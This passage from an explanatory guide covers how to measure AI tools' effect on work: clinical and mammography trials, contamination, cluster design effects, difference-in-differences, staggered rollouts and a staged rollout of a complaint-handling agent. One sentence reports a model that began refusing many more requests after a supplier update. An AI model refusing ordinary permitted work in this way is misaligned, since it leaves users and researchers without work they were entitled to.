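AI looks worse in the bottom row only because most of its patients came from the clinic where more treatments fail.

The groups in the Penda trial were similarly uneven across clinics. The Zimmerman clinic provided 1,088 patients in the AI group and 401 in the control group, while the Pipeline clinic provided 90 and 585. With only about six clinicians per clinic, chance can easily give one clinic mostly AI users. Agweyu and colleagues' statistical model accounts for differences between clinics and between clinicians, which makes the comparison fairer.

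Differences between the clinics are therefore a likely reason for the reversal. The estimated effect favoured AI in 14 of the 16 clinics, which fits this explanation. But these 14 estimates aren't independent confirmations, because each clinic had only about 12 failures and the statistical model therefore moves its estimate towards the overall average.

The adjusted result is the more credible of the two but still imprecise. The researchers estimate five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more. They designed the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate, from 2 to 1 percent, so it was too small to detect a modest benefit reliably.

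#### Better notes, but no clear benefit for patients

A process measure records how well people did the work, while a final outcome records what happened as a result. AI Consult clearly improved the process measures. When doctors reviewed the records of 2,000 visits, the odds of a better rating for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the notes were about 1.7 times as high in the AI group.

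One reason patients didn't clearly benefit is that many illnesses in primary care get better whatever the clinician does, as Alastair Denniston, one of the researchers, says in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. Better decisions may then change patients' health too little to measure. Detecting modest changes in rare events such as deaths could take more than 100,000 patients.

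The notes may also have improved more than the care. Clinicians could copy parts of the AI's advice into the record, which would raise the rating even if their treatment didn't change. The trial found no clear difference between the groups in several specific decisions. For example, 76 percent of patients with a fever in the AI group received antibiotics, compared with 79 percent in the control group.

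The AI showed some signs of practical value. Spending on antibiotics was about $0.15 lower per patient with AI. That difference is larger than the $0.04 it cost to run the model, but the comparison leaves out the system's other costs. The median consultation took 11 minutes in both groups, so reading the advice doesn't seem to have added much time.

#### How clinicians handled red alerts

Agweyu and colleagues had doctors review 1,000 cases in which AI Consult gave a red alert. The reviewers rated the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 91.8 percent of cases, and as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 4.2 percent. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5 percent of cases, partly in 57.3 percent and not at all in 23.2 percent. The reviewers considered the clinician's response justified in only 28.4 percent of cases.

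These figures suggest under-reliance, which may have reduced any benefit to patients. But they don't show that patients would have done better if clinicians had followed every alert, because the trial didn't assign clinicians to follow the advice. It used an intention-to-treat analysis, which compares all patients by their clinician's assigned group, whether or not the clinician used the advice. This preserves the random assignment, so the result is the effect of offering AI advice in ordinary work.

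#### The earlier Penda study

Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, reported more striking results for the same tool. Their quality-improvement study covered 39,849 visits between January and April 2025. Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. Physicians who didn't know which group each visit belonged to rated the records of 5,666 visits and found 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors in the AI group.

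Despite the difference in these numbers, both studies found better records and no clear change for patients. In follow-up calls for the earlier study, 3.8 percent of patients in the AI group and 4.3 percent in the other group said they weren't feeling better, a difference that wasn't statistically significant.

The error rates help explain why. Korom and colleagues estimate that AI prevented one treatment error for every 13.9 visits, or about 7 per 100. If that was a 13 percent reduction, the raters must have found treatment errors in roughly 55 percent of visits without AI. Only about 2 percent of patients in the later trial had a treatment failure within two weeks, so most of what raters call an error probably has no visible effect in that time.

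In the earlier study, Penda also did more to encourage clinicians to follow the tool's advice. The tool ran in shadow mode for the control group, so Penda could count the red alerts those clinicians would have received and left unresolved. In the first month, clinicians who saw the alerts left only slightly fewer problems unresolved than those who didn't. Penda then introduced coaching and showed clinicians how they compared with their colleagues, after which the tool's effect grew. The study measured the combined effect of the tool and the campaign to promote it, while the later trial offered no extra incentives to use the advice.

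OpenAI funded the earlier study, took part in its analysis and selected the physicians who rated the visits. The Gates Foundation funded the later trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice for the tool but had no role in the trial's analysis.

#### Contamination

Contamination happens when people in the control group get some of the benefit of the AI system. It makes the two groups more alike, so the measured effect is usually too small. If a share c of control patients receive the full benefit, then

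measured difference = (1 − c) × true difference

Suppose AI reduces treatment failures from 2.0 to 1.5 percent, a true difference of 0.5 percentage points. If a fifth of the control patients also benefit from the AI, the control group's failure rate falls to 1.9 percent and the measured difference falls to 0.4 points. If c is the share of control patients who benefit, the trial needs about 1/(1 − c)² times as many patients to detect the effect, here 56 percent more.

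At Penda, a software error gave some control clinicians access to AI Consult, but only in 45 consultations (0.4 percent). Conversations between colleagues are harder to count. Clinicians may also have learned from using the tool before the trial. During the earlier study, the share of visits in the AI group that started with a red alert fell from 45 to 35 percent, which suggests that clinicians had begun to avoid the problems the tool flags. The later trial started only four days after that study ended, so some of its control clinicians had used the tool until shortly before the trial, unless all of them had been in the earlier control group.

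This learning is also a reason not to assign AI Consult by patient. Each clinician would have treated patients in both groups, so her control patients would have benefited from what she had learned by using the tool.

#### The design effect

Cluster randomisation reduces contamination, but it needs more patients. Two patients of the same clinician are likely to have somewhat similar results, because a good clinician helps both and a poor one fails both. A second patient of the same clinician therefore adds less information than a patient of a different one. The design effect measures this loss:

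design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of patients per clinician, and ρ (rho), the intracluster correlation, is the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between clinicians. Dividing the total number of patients by the design effect gives the number of independent patients who would provide the same information.

The analysis included 9,347 patients, or about 91 per clinician. If we assume ρ is 0.01, the design effect is 1 + 90 × 0.01 = 1.9, so the effective sample size is about 4,900 independent patients. When Agweyu and colleagues planned the trial, they used a design effect of 1.5, which implies a ρ of about 0.006 and an effective sample size of about 6,200.

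Adding clinicians helps more than adding patients for each clinician:

| Design, with ρ = 0.01 | Patients | Design effect | Equivalent independent patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in the trial | 9,347 | 1.9 | about 4,900 |
| Twice as many patients per clinician | 18,694 | 2.81 | about 6,700 |
| Twice as many clinicians | 18,694 | 1.9 | about 9,800 |

One clinician's patients, however many there are, provide no more information than 1/ρ independent patients would, which is 100 in this example. The same limit applies to an office trial that assigns AI to whole teams. Thousands of documents from four teams may provide little evidence about the AI's effect, because one team may have a better manager.

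### Assignment by patient: the MASAI mammography trial

Breast screening is better suited to assignment by patient because radiologists read each scan separately, after the woman has gone home. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every scan. The MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to this standard double reading or to reading with AI support. According to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, the AI gave each scan a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists read it. It also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

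Radiologists' workload fell by 44.2 percent, according to Sánchez. If that figure counts readings, about 88 percent of the scans in the AI group had only one reader. The saving came from sending fewer scans to a second radiologist, so unlike at Penda, it didn't depend on whether people accepted the AI's advice. A count of readings wouldn't show whether each one took longer with AI.

Despite the lower workload, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it, an increase of 29 percent. But screening can also raise this number by detecting slow-growing cancers that would never have caused harm. The trial's main outcome was therefore the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due, or within two years.

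The final results appeared in 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it, a ratio of 0.88 (95 percent confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18).

MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new method is worse than the old one by more than a set margin. The researchers had set the margin at 20 percent, so the upper end of the confidence interval had to be below 1.20. It was 1.18, a narrow pass. There were 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without it, which fits the "fewer missed cancer cases" in Lund University's headline. But the confidence interval runs from 35 percent fewer to 18 percent more, so the trial shows that AI-supported reading isn't much worse on this measure but doesn't show that it is better.

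Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening detects, was 80.5 percent with AI and 73.8 percent without it. These figures add limited independent evidence because they are calculated from the same two counts. With AI, 6.4/(6.4 + 1.55) is about 80.5 percent. Extra detected cancers raise sensitivity whether or not they would ever have become dangerous.

The AI group had 1.4 more detected cancers per 1,000 women but only about 0.2 fewer interval cancers, so without AI, most of the extra cancers would probably not have been diagnosed within two years. Finding them early may save lives, or may lead to treatment that some women didn't need. As Sánchez points out, MASAI didn't measure deaths from breast cancer or overdiagnosis. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom screening correctly clears, was 98.5 percent in both groups, so the false alarm rate didn't rise.

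The trial is good evidence that AI can reduce radiologists' workload without a large loss of accuracy. It is stronger evidence than a high score on stored scans because radiologists used the system in the actual screening programme and researchers followed the women for two years.

### Practical problems in trials of AI

Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 experts in July and August 2025 for their study of human uplift trials. The trials the experts discussed had from under 20 to nearly 5,000 participants, with a median of 110. Only one of the experts worked at an AI company, so the interviews cover outside research better than companies' own trials.

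#### Systems that change during the trial

Suppliers may change the model and its permission settings, sometimes without telling researchers. One expert found that a model had started to refuse many more requests than it did when the team designed the experiment. If an update reaches everyone in the AI group at once, the comparison with the control group can remain fair, but the result is an average over several versions. If participants use different versions at the same time, the researchers no longer know what they are testing.

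Paskov and colleagues recommend that suppliers keep a fixed version of a model available for the length of a trial. It is unclear which version the Penda trial used. The report lists a May 2025 release of GPT-4o, but the trial started on 22 April, so either the model changed early in the trial or the label is inexact.

If a trial fixes the version of the system it tests, that version may be out of date by the time the results appear. The Penda trial finished enrolling patients in July 2025, and the journal accepted the paper in June 2026.

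#### Control groups that use AI anyway

People in the control group of an AI trial can get the treatment more easily than those in a drug trial, because anyone with an internet connection can use a chatbot. METR found three breaches of its ban on AI tools in 54 screen recordings. Work without AI is also hard to define. METR allowed search engines in its control condition, although some of them use AI.

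Researchers can block websites, provide restricted laptops or schedule the two groups at different times. Some experts suggested an amnesty at the end, when participants can admit to using AI without losing their payment. But removing everyone who admits it can bias the comparison, because the people who broke the rules may have had the hardest tasks. Reporting the result for all participants in their assigned groups is safer, with a separate estimate of how much it changes when the rule-breakers are excluded.

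#### Users' skills and expectations

A person who has never used a chatbot may gain little from one at first and much more after six months of practice. A trial with beginners can therefore underestimate the later benefit, while a trial with enthusiasts can overestimate what most staff would gain. Researchers can measure participants' skill beforehand and randomise separately within each skill level, which balances skill across the groups and lets them compare the benefit at each level. They can also train everyone first, but the result then applies to trained users.

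Participants nearly always know whether they are using AI, unlike patients in a placebo-controlled drug trial. They may work harder because they expect the tool to help, or lose interest because they are in the group without it. Researchers can still hide who used AI from the people who judge the results, as the Penda trial did with its callers and its panel of doctors.

A trial measures what its participants achieved with one version of a system, but managers often want to know how the system will perform next year, once staff are used to it and the model has improved. One expert complained that AI developers often don't even report whether participants had a day or a week for the task, which makes it hard to judge how far the result applies elsewhere.

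## How can users of an AI system be compared with a baseline without random assignment?

Many organisations can't run a controlled trial, often because staff already use the AI system by the time anyone asks whether it helps. They can still do a cohort comparison, which measures users against similar non-users or against their own earlier results. The simplest versions need only ordinary work records, but they often give badly wrong results.

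Suppose the travel clerks who use the agent finish 30 bookings a day and the others finish 20. The fastest clerks may have been the first to try the agent, and might have finished 28 without it. Clerks may also use it mostly for easy requests, such as a return flight between two large cities. Both are selection effects, and they also weaken the evidence from Anthropic's figure of about 25 percent more pull requests from users of its automated mode.

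Comparing clerks with their own earlier results removes lasting differences between people, but it mixes the agent's effect with the effects of anything else that changed at the same time, such as a tidier request form or the end of the holiday rush. If a manager gives the agent to clerks who have just had an unusually slow month, most of them would return to their normal pace even without it, an effect called regression to the mean.

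### Difference-in-differences

A better method uses the non-users to estimate how much the users would have changed without AI. In this invented case, some teams start using AI and others don't:

| Finished items per week | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams with AI | 10 | 18 | +8 |
| Teams without AI | 10 | 13 | +3 |

A before-and-after comparison would credit AI with all eight extra items. But the teams without AI also improved by three, perhaps because of a new request form, so the estimated effect is

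(18 − 10) − (13 − 10) = 5

This is called difference-in-differences because it subtracts one change from another. The groups needn't start at the same level. If the teams without AI had gone from 7 to 10, the estimate would still be 5, whereas comparing the groups only at the end would give 8.

The estimate depends on the parallel-trends assumption that, without AI, the teams that adopted it would have changed by the same amount as the other teams. Nobody can check this directly, because those teams did adopt AI.

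The assumption that both groups would have changed equally without AI also depends on whether we measure change in items or in percentages. Suppose the teams with AI go from 10 items to 18, while the larger teams without AI go from 20 to 26. If the AI teams would also have gained six items without AI, they would have reached 16, and the effect of AI is 2 items. If they would have grown by the same 30 percent, they would have reached 13, and the effect is 5 items. Researchers should choose the scale before they see the results.

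#### Checking the assumption

The usual check is to look at earlier periods. If the two groups moved together for several months before adoption, they would more likely have continued to do so without AI. Suppose instead that the AI teams had risen from 8 to 10 items in the period before adoption while the others stayed at 10. If the AI teams would have gained another two items on the others without AI, then AI caused only three of the five extra items.

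Passing this check doesn't prove the assumption. With few teams or noisy data, the check can miss a real difference in trends. Another change may also coincide with adoption. For example, a new manager might introduce AI and cancel half the meetings.

The comparison also fails if AI affects the teams that don't have it. Suppose the AI teams finish one item a week that the other teams would otherwise have done. Without this transfer, the AI teams would have finished 17 and the others 14, so the true effect is 3. The estimate is 5 because the transfer adds one item to the AI teams' count and takes one from the others'.

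### Staggered rollouts

Companies often introduce a system to one group at a time because they have too few trainers or licences to start everywhere at once. In this staggered rollout, the groups still waiting serve as a baseline for those that have started. Because groups start in different months, an outside event in a single month is less likely to explain the result.

The analysis can go wrong if it also uses groups that already have AI as a comparison. Suppose AI adds two items in a team's first month and six in its second, and nothing else changes. Team A starts in month 2 and Team B in month 3:

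| | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team A | 10 | 12 | 16 |
| Team B | 10 | 10 | 12 |

Between months 2 and 3, Team B gains two items and Team A gains four. Using Team A as the baseline gives an effect of −2, although AI increased Team B's output by 2. A standard regression with one term for each team and one for each month can include such comparisons. In the study of 802 developers at a software company, the estimate was about two thirds smaller when the researchers compared adopters only with developers who hadn't yet adopted.

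#### Randomising the order

In a stepped-wedge trial, researchers draw the order of the rollout at random. Every group starts without the system and ends with it, and chance decides when each one switches. With four teams, the plan might look like this:

| | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 | Month 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawn first | No AI | AI | AI | AI | AI |
| Drawn second | No AI | No AI | AI | AI | AI |
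| Drawn third | No AI | No AI | No AI | AI | AI |
| Drawn fourth | No AI | No AI | No AI | No AI | AI |

Because the order is random, keen teams are no more likely than others to start early. But the analysis still has to account for changes over time, because the months with AI come later. In this plan, the average month with AI is month 4, and the average month without it is month 2. If every team would have improved by one item a month anyway, a simple comparison of all AI months with all other months would show a gain of two items even if AI did nothing.

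A stepped-wedge trial suits an organisation that has already decided to give everyone the system. It may also reduce the refusals that spoiled METR's second developer experiment, since nobody has to go without AI permanently. However, waiting teams may start early with their own accounts, and later teams may get a newer version of the system. After month 5, no team is left without AI, so the trial can't directly measure whether the benefit lasts.

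### Customer support agents and GPT-3

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) used a staggered rollout to study 5,172 human customer support agents at a large American company that sells business software. The AI tool suggested replies during chats with customers, and the agents could use, edit or ignore them. The tool was based on GPT-3, and most of the rollout took place in the autumn of 2020 and the following winter. The results are therefore now mainly of historical interest, but they are still a good example of how much the choice of comparison matters.

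Access to the AI tool spread slowly because each agent first had to attend a three-hour training session, and only two people could teach it. Managers tried to put members of the same team in different sessions to avoid disrupting the service. The average share of a team's active agents who had the tool rose from 5 percent in October 2020 to 70 percent by January 2021. The researchers could therefore compare many agents who had the tool with colleagues who did the same job in the same month without it.

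The main outcome was the number of chats an agent resolved per hour:

| Comparison | Gain in chats resolved per hour | Gain in percent |
|---|---|---|
| Agents with AI against agents who never got it | 0.8 (2.5 against 1.7) | 47% |
| Agents who got AI, after against before | 0.5 (2.5 against 2.0) | 25% |
| Adjusted for month and location | 0.47 | 23.9% |
| Also adjusted for the individual agent and months of experience | 0.30 | 15.2% |

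The agents who got the tool were resolving more chats than the others before they had it, which is why the top row overstates the effect so much. They also gained experience during the study, so they would have improved somewhat without AI.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that agents' output rose in the first month with the tool, grew slightly in the second and then stayed at that level. A gradual trend cannot easily explain a sudden rise that came when each agent started using the tool. The average chat shortened by 3.7 minutes, from about 43, while customer satisfaction hardly changed. Output rose by about 30 percent among less skilled agents. The most skilled agents gained little speed, and the quality of their chats fell slightly.

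Managers chose who attended each session, so they may have favoured agents who were about to improve. To test this, the researchers replaced each agent's start date with the date the first person on their team got access. The estimate rose from 0.30 to 0.55 chats per hour, which is evidence that favouritism did not inflate the result, but also shows that the size of the effect depends on the method. The company had run a randomised pilot with about 50 agents, but the researchers had no record of who was in its control group. They instead compared the pilot's AI users with all other agents who didn't have the tool and found similar effects, but this comparison was not randomised.

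A resolved chat may also leave the customer's problem unsolved. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in Alibaba's customer service, found that AI shortened chats and improved ratings but did not reduce the number of customers who came back within three days.

### Open-source projects that adopted Cursor

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) applied difference-in-differences to software projects that adopted Cursor, the code editor most developers used in METR's first trial. The researchers couldn't see who used Cursor, so they searched GitHub for the configuration files that tell it how to behave in a project, and took the date of the first such file as the adoption date. They kept 806 projects that had at least ten stars (GitHub's bookmarks) and adopted Cursor between January 2024 and March 2025.

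To find a baseline, the study estimated how likely each project was to adopt Cursor, given its age and activity over the previous months. It then matched each adopter with up to three projects that had a similar estimated likelihood and the same main programming language but no Cursor files. This produced 1,380 comparison projects.

The researchers avoided using earlier adopters as a baseline by fitting their model only to months without Cursor. The model estimates each project's usual level and the general trend in each month, then predicts what each adopter would have done without Cursor. The effect is the difference between the actual figure and the prediction, averaged over all months after adoption. As a check, they estimated "effects" for the period from six to two months before adoption, when Cursor should have had no effect. All five outcomes passed this test.

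| Outcome | Estimated change after adoption | Approximate 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Commits per month | +2.6% | −6% to +12% |
| Lines added per month | +28.6% | +4% to +58% |
| Warnings from automated code checks | +30.3% | +18% to +44% |
| Share of duplicated lines | +7.0% | −2% to +17% |
| Code complexity | +41.6% | +27% to +57% |

Activity rose only briefly, which the averages don't show. Commits rose by an estimated 55 percent in the first month and 15 percent in the second, and neither commits nor lines added showed a significant gain after that. The increases in warnings and complexity lasted. A team that evaluated Cursor after six weeks would therefore have seen most of the benefit but little of the lasting harm to the code.

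Part of the burst may come from how He and colleagues dated adoption. A project counts as an adopter once someone commits a Cursor file, so its adoption month always contains some activity, while a comparison project may have been idle that month. The researchers repeated the analysis using only months with at least one commit, and again using only months with at least ten. The main findings remained but were weaker, so idle months probably explain some, but not all, of the burst.

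It is less clear why the gains faded. The researchers' further models suggest that complex code slows later work, but complexity would have had to increase several-fold to cancel the gain, and it rose by only about 42 percent. They think many developers lost enthusiasm and used Cursor less. As evidence, they report that output stayed higher in months when developers edited their Cursor files. This evidence is weak, because any month in which someone edits a file is by definition an active month.

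The rise in warnings is also open to interpretation. In one of the further models, which adjusts for project size, Cursor has no significant effect on warnings. The researchers conclude that projects mostly had more warnings because they had more code. But the main model also adjusts for lines of code and still shows 30 percent more warnings, so the two results are hard to reconcile. The evidence that complexity increased is stronger because both models show an increase, although it is only about 9 percent in the further model.

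These estimates compare Cursor with ordinary practice, which already included AI. Of the 806 adopters, 345 showed signs of possible GitHub Copilot use, and many developers in both groups may have used chatbots without leaving a trace. The study also ended in August 2025. Open-source volunteers can drop a tool more easily than employees whose company has paid for it.

### When AI changes which tasks people do

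Counting finished items assumes that an item is worth the same before and after AI. But people who can suddenly do one kind of task faster will do more of it, including some tasks that weren't worth doing before. METR therefore distinguishes three measures of uplift:

- Uplift on old tasks: how many times faster AI makes the tasks people would do without it.
- Uplift on new tasks: how many times longer the tasks people do with AI would take without it.
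- Uplift in value: how many times more valuable their total work becomes once they have rearranged their time.

In METR's example, a software engineer splits an eight-hour workday equally between writing documents and writing pull requests. Each document or pull request takes an hour. AI halves the time needed for a pull request but doesn't change the time needed for a document.

| | Documents | Pull requests | Time without AI | Time with AI | Uplift |
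|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old tasks | 4 | 4 | 8 hours | 6 hours | 8/6, or +33% |
| New tasks | 4 | 8 | 12 hours | 8 hours | 12/8, or +50% |

Under certain conditions, the uplift in value lies between these two figures. It is at least 33 percent because the engineer could finish the old tasks in six hours and use the other two to do a third more of everything. She can only do better by choosing a different mix of tasks.

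The upper limit follows from what she chose before AI. Without AI, the new tasks would take 12 hours, so in eight hours she could have done two thirds of them, or about 2.7 documents and 5.3 pull requests. She chose to do four of each instead, so four of each must have been worth at least as much to her. The new work is therefore worth at most 1.5 times the old. For example, if value equals √(documents × pull requests), it rises from 4 to about 5.7, or by 41 percent.

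#### When the ordering holds

Cunningham and Whitfill (2026), in *Formal Uplift*, set out the conditions. The person must divide a fixed amount of time to produce the most value, both before and after AI. AI must not make any task slower. The value of the work must be homogeneous of degree one, meaning that doing twice as much of everything is worth exactly twice as much. This last condition fails if, for example, nobody has time to read a second set of documents.

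People also need to know how much AI helps with each task, and METR's first developer trial showed how wrong they can be about this. Suppose the engineer mistakenly thinks AI speeds up documents, and writes six documents and four pull requests. This work would take ten hours without AI but takes eight with it, so the uplift on new tasks is 25 percent. By the same formula, value rises by only 22 percent. Both figures are now below the 33 percent uplift on old tasks.

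The limits can also be too far apart to be useful. If a pull request takes five hours without AI and one hour with it, the three measures are 67 percent for old tasks, 124 percent for value and 200 percent for new tasks.

The gap is largest for what Cunningham and Whitfill call "Cadillac tasks", which people do in large numbers only because AI has made them easy. One of the two began building apps for his own use once a model could build a working one in a single attempt. Each app might have taken him months by hand, so his uplift on new tasks is very large. But he had built almost none before, which suggests that they weren't worth much to him.

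A difference-in-differences estimate of how many items teams finish doesn't measure how valuable those items are. If teams using AI finish five more items than expected, those items may be work that customers had long wanted or reports that nobody reads. An evaluator can reduce this uncertainty by recording before the rollout which kinds of work matter most and then counting those separately.

### When the baseline itself moves

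All these methods treat work without AI as a fixed baseline. But people who use AI regularly may become better or worse at working without it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) found signs of a decline in unaided performance among 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres.

In a colonoscopy, doctors examine the bowel with a camera and look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma or cancer. In late 2021 the centres introduced an AI system that marks suspicious growths on the screen. The system was active on some days and off on others, so the researchers could compare the detection rate in examinations without AI from the three months before its introduction and the three months after. They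 also reported the rate with AI.

| Examinations | Number | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI, before its introduction | 795 | 28.4% |
| Without AI, after its introduction | 648 | 22.4% |
| With AI, after its introduction | 734 | 25.3% |

Detection without AI fell by 6.0 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) after the system arrived, so the apparent effect of AI depends on the baseline. Detection with AI was about 3 points higher than detection without it in the same period, but about 3 points lower than detection before the system arrived. Neither 3-point difference is statistically significant. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier randomised trials may have overestimated the benefit of AI if their doctors had grown used to it and performed worse in the control group.

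The fall is a before-and-after result without a comparison group, so other changes could have caused it. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, and the centres filled the free places with patients from their waiting lists. The total number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. The new patients may have been less likely to have adenomas, or the doctors may have spent less time on each examination. The researchers couldn't check the second possibility because they had no data on how long doctors took to inspect the bowel.

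The fall remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex, but adjustment can't account for differences that nobody recorded. The two centres with the highest rates beforehand also had the largest falls, which could be regression to the mean. Sánchez suggests seasonal variation as another possible cause. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, also warned against blaming AI alone, in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025). Similar Polish centres that hadn't introduced AI would have been a useful comparison group, since the suspension affected them too.

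A later Norwegian study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no clear loss of skill after AI was removed. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI, and measured how often they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. Among experienced doctors, the rate was 28.3 percent before AI and 27.2 percent afterwards. Among inexperienced doctors, it rose from 31.9 percent to 39.5 percent with AI and was 36.3 percent afterwards.

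This doesn't rule out the Polish result. For experienced doctors, the odds ratio for detection after AI compared with before was 0.93 (95 percent confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). The lower end corresponds to a fall of roughly 5 percentage points. The inexperienced doctors' last phase came well over a year after their first, so ordinary learning could have hidden some loss of skill. Pedersen and colleagues also note that their doctors had stopped using AI, while the Polish doctors were switching between days with and without it. Relying on AI might weaken attention only while people still use it.

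Users' baseline performance can also rise as they learn from the AI system. When the customer support tool broke down, agents who had used it were still more productive than before they got it, especially if they had followed its suggestions closely. In the first Penda study, clinicians' records triggered fewer alerts as they gained experience with the tool. If users learn in this way, comparing their days with and without the system will understate its total effect.

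An organisation should measure performance before anyone uses the system and, if possible, keep following a group that never uses it. The earlier baseline helps it judge whether introducing the system was worthwhile. A comparison with current work done without AI is more relevant to deciding whether staff should have the system switched on today.

### Asking people how much AI helps

If no baseline exists, an organisation can ask staff to compare their work with how they imagine it would have gone without AI. METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers and managers, between February and April 2026. The median respondent thought AI had made them three times as fast. When METR asked in three different ways about the value of their work rather than their speed, the median estimates were between 1.4 and 2 times the value without AI.

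Using AI for more low-value work would produce this kind of gap between speed and value. METR gives the example of an academic who spends a tenth of the week using AI to build a website that would otherwise take 30 times as long. The whole week's work would take 0.9 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9 times as long without AI, even if the website adds little to the research.

Several findings cast doubt on the size of the reported gains. In METR's first developer trial, people overestimated the time AI saved by about 40 percentage points. METR's own staff, who know that result well, reported the smallest gains in value of any group in the survey, though their work may also differ. METR also examined seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. It could check public work by two of them, and concluded that both had overstated their gains.

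Only about 2 percent of the people METR emailed responded, and those with strong views on AI may have been more willing to take part. Most answers were reasonably consistent with one another, but someone who misjudges how they would work without AI can make the same error in several answers.

The median respondent also said they would give up 29 percent of their salary for a month to keep their AI tools. METR considers this weak evidence, partly because employers receive much of the benefit of faster work. For a future survey, it suggests taking away some people's access for a month, with a known probability, so that respondents' answers have consequences. If researchers chose those people at random, they could also compare their work during that month with the work of people who kept access.

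## In what order should the tests be run, and what does each result justify?

Organisations usually run the cheapest and safest tests first, so that only systems that pass them reach customers or patients. In this invented example, an online shop that sells household appliances receives 10,000 complaints a week. It wants an AI agent to read each complaint, draft a reply and propose a refund if the shop owes one. At first a clerk must approve every reply and refund, but the shop hopes to let the agent issue some refunds by itself later.

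Clerks now spend 12 minutes on a complaint. Customers reopen 8 percent of cases, which take another 15 minutes each, so the average is 13.2 minutes. The shop tracks four measures:

- Time to a resolved complaint: all staff minutes per complaint, including review and work on reopened cases.
- Wrong refunds that get through: refunds that the shop didn't owe, or of the wrong amount. Auditors who don't know whether the agent was involved now find 10 per 1,000 complaints.
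- Reopened cases: the share of customers who come back within 14 days.
- Catch rate: the share of planted errors that reviewers reject.

The shop needs all four because improving one can easily make another worse. An agent that refused every refund would issue no wrong refunds, but more customers would contact the shop again. Clerks who approved every draft would be fast but would catch no errors.

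### Setting limits in advance

The shop should set its limits before it sees any results, because people may be tempted to move them afterward. A minute of a clerk's time costs $0.50 and the average wrong refund costs $250. If the agent saves 4 minutes per complaint, it saves $2,000 per 1,000 complaints, which eight extra wrong refunds would cancel out. The shop decides to accept at most five extra, which makes the limit 15 wrong refunds per 1,000 complaints.

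If the agent drafts e wrong refunds per 1,000 complaints and reviewers catch a share d of them, then

wrong refunds that get through = e(1 − d)

An offline test measures e but not d, the share of errors that clerks catch. The shop provisionally assumes that d will be 70 percent, so e can be at most 15/0.3 = 50.

| Stage | Question | Main measure | Continue if | Stop if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline test on 1,000 old complaints | Is the agent worth testing further? | Wrong refunds drafted | At most 50 per 1,000 | No version gets below 50 |
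| Shadow mode on 4,000 live complaints | Does it do as well on current cases? | Wrong refunds drafted, forecast time | At most 50 per 1,000, and at least 2 minutes saved | The agent affects a live case |
| Drafts with human approval, 6 clerks | Can clerks spot its mistakes? | Catch rate | At least 70% | A refund goes out without approval |
| Randomised limited release, 60 clerks | Does the whole process improve? | All four | At least 2 minutes saved, at most 15 wrong refunds per 1,000 and 10% reopened | A weekly audit finds over 30 wrong refunds per 1,000 |
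| Wider release | Does the benefit last? | All four, monthly | The same limits hold | A larger audit confirms a breach |

If a result meets neither condition, the shop repairs the system and repeats the stage. The limit for stopping the limited release early is looser than the final one because chance has more effect on a weekly audit, which covers fewer cases.

### Three passes and a failure

| Stage | Result | What it justified |
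|---|---|---|
| Offline test | 40 wrong refunds drafted per 1,000 | Running the agent on live complaints, with its output hidden |
| Shadow mode | 42 per 1,000 (95 percent confidence interval about 36 to 48) | Showing drafts to a few clerks |
| Human approval | 166 of 200 planted errors caught, or 83% (interval 77 to 88) | A randomised comparison |
| Limited release | 25 wrong refunds per 1,000 got through | Repairs, but no wider release |

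The forecasts before the limited release were favorable. In shadow mode, experts took 4 minutes to review a draft and found 70 percent usable. Redoing the other 30 percent by hand, at 12 minutes each, would bring the average to 4 + 0.3 × 12 = 7.6 minutes per case, or 8.8 minutes if cases were reopened at the usual rate. With a catch rate of 83 percent, about 7 wrong refunds per 1,000 would get through, fewer than clerks let through without the agent.

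The shop then randomly assigned 30 clerks to work with the agent and 30 to work without it. Each group handled 20,000 complaints in four weeks, and the auditors checked 5,000 from each.

| Measure | Without the agent | With the agent | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to a resolved complaint | 13.2 min | 7.5 min | 11.2 min |
| Wrong refunds per 1,000 | 10 | 25 | 15 |
| Reopened cases | 8% | 14% | 10% |
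| Catch rate on planted errors | | 40% | 70% |

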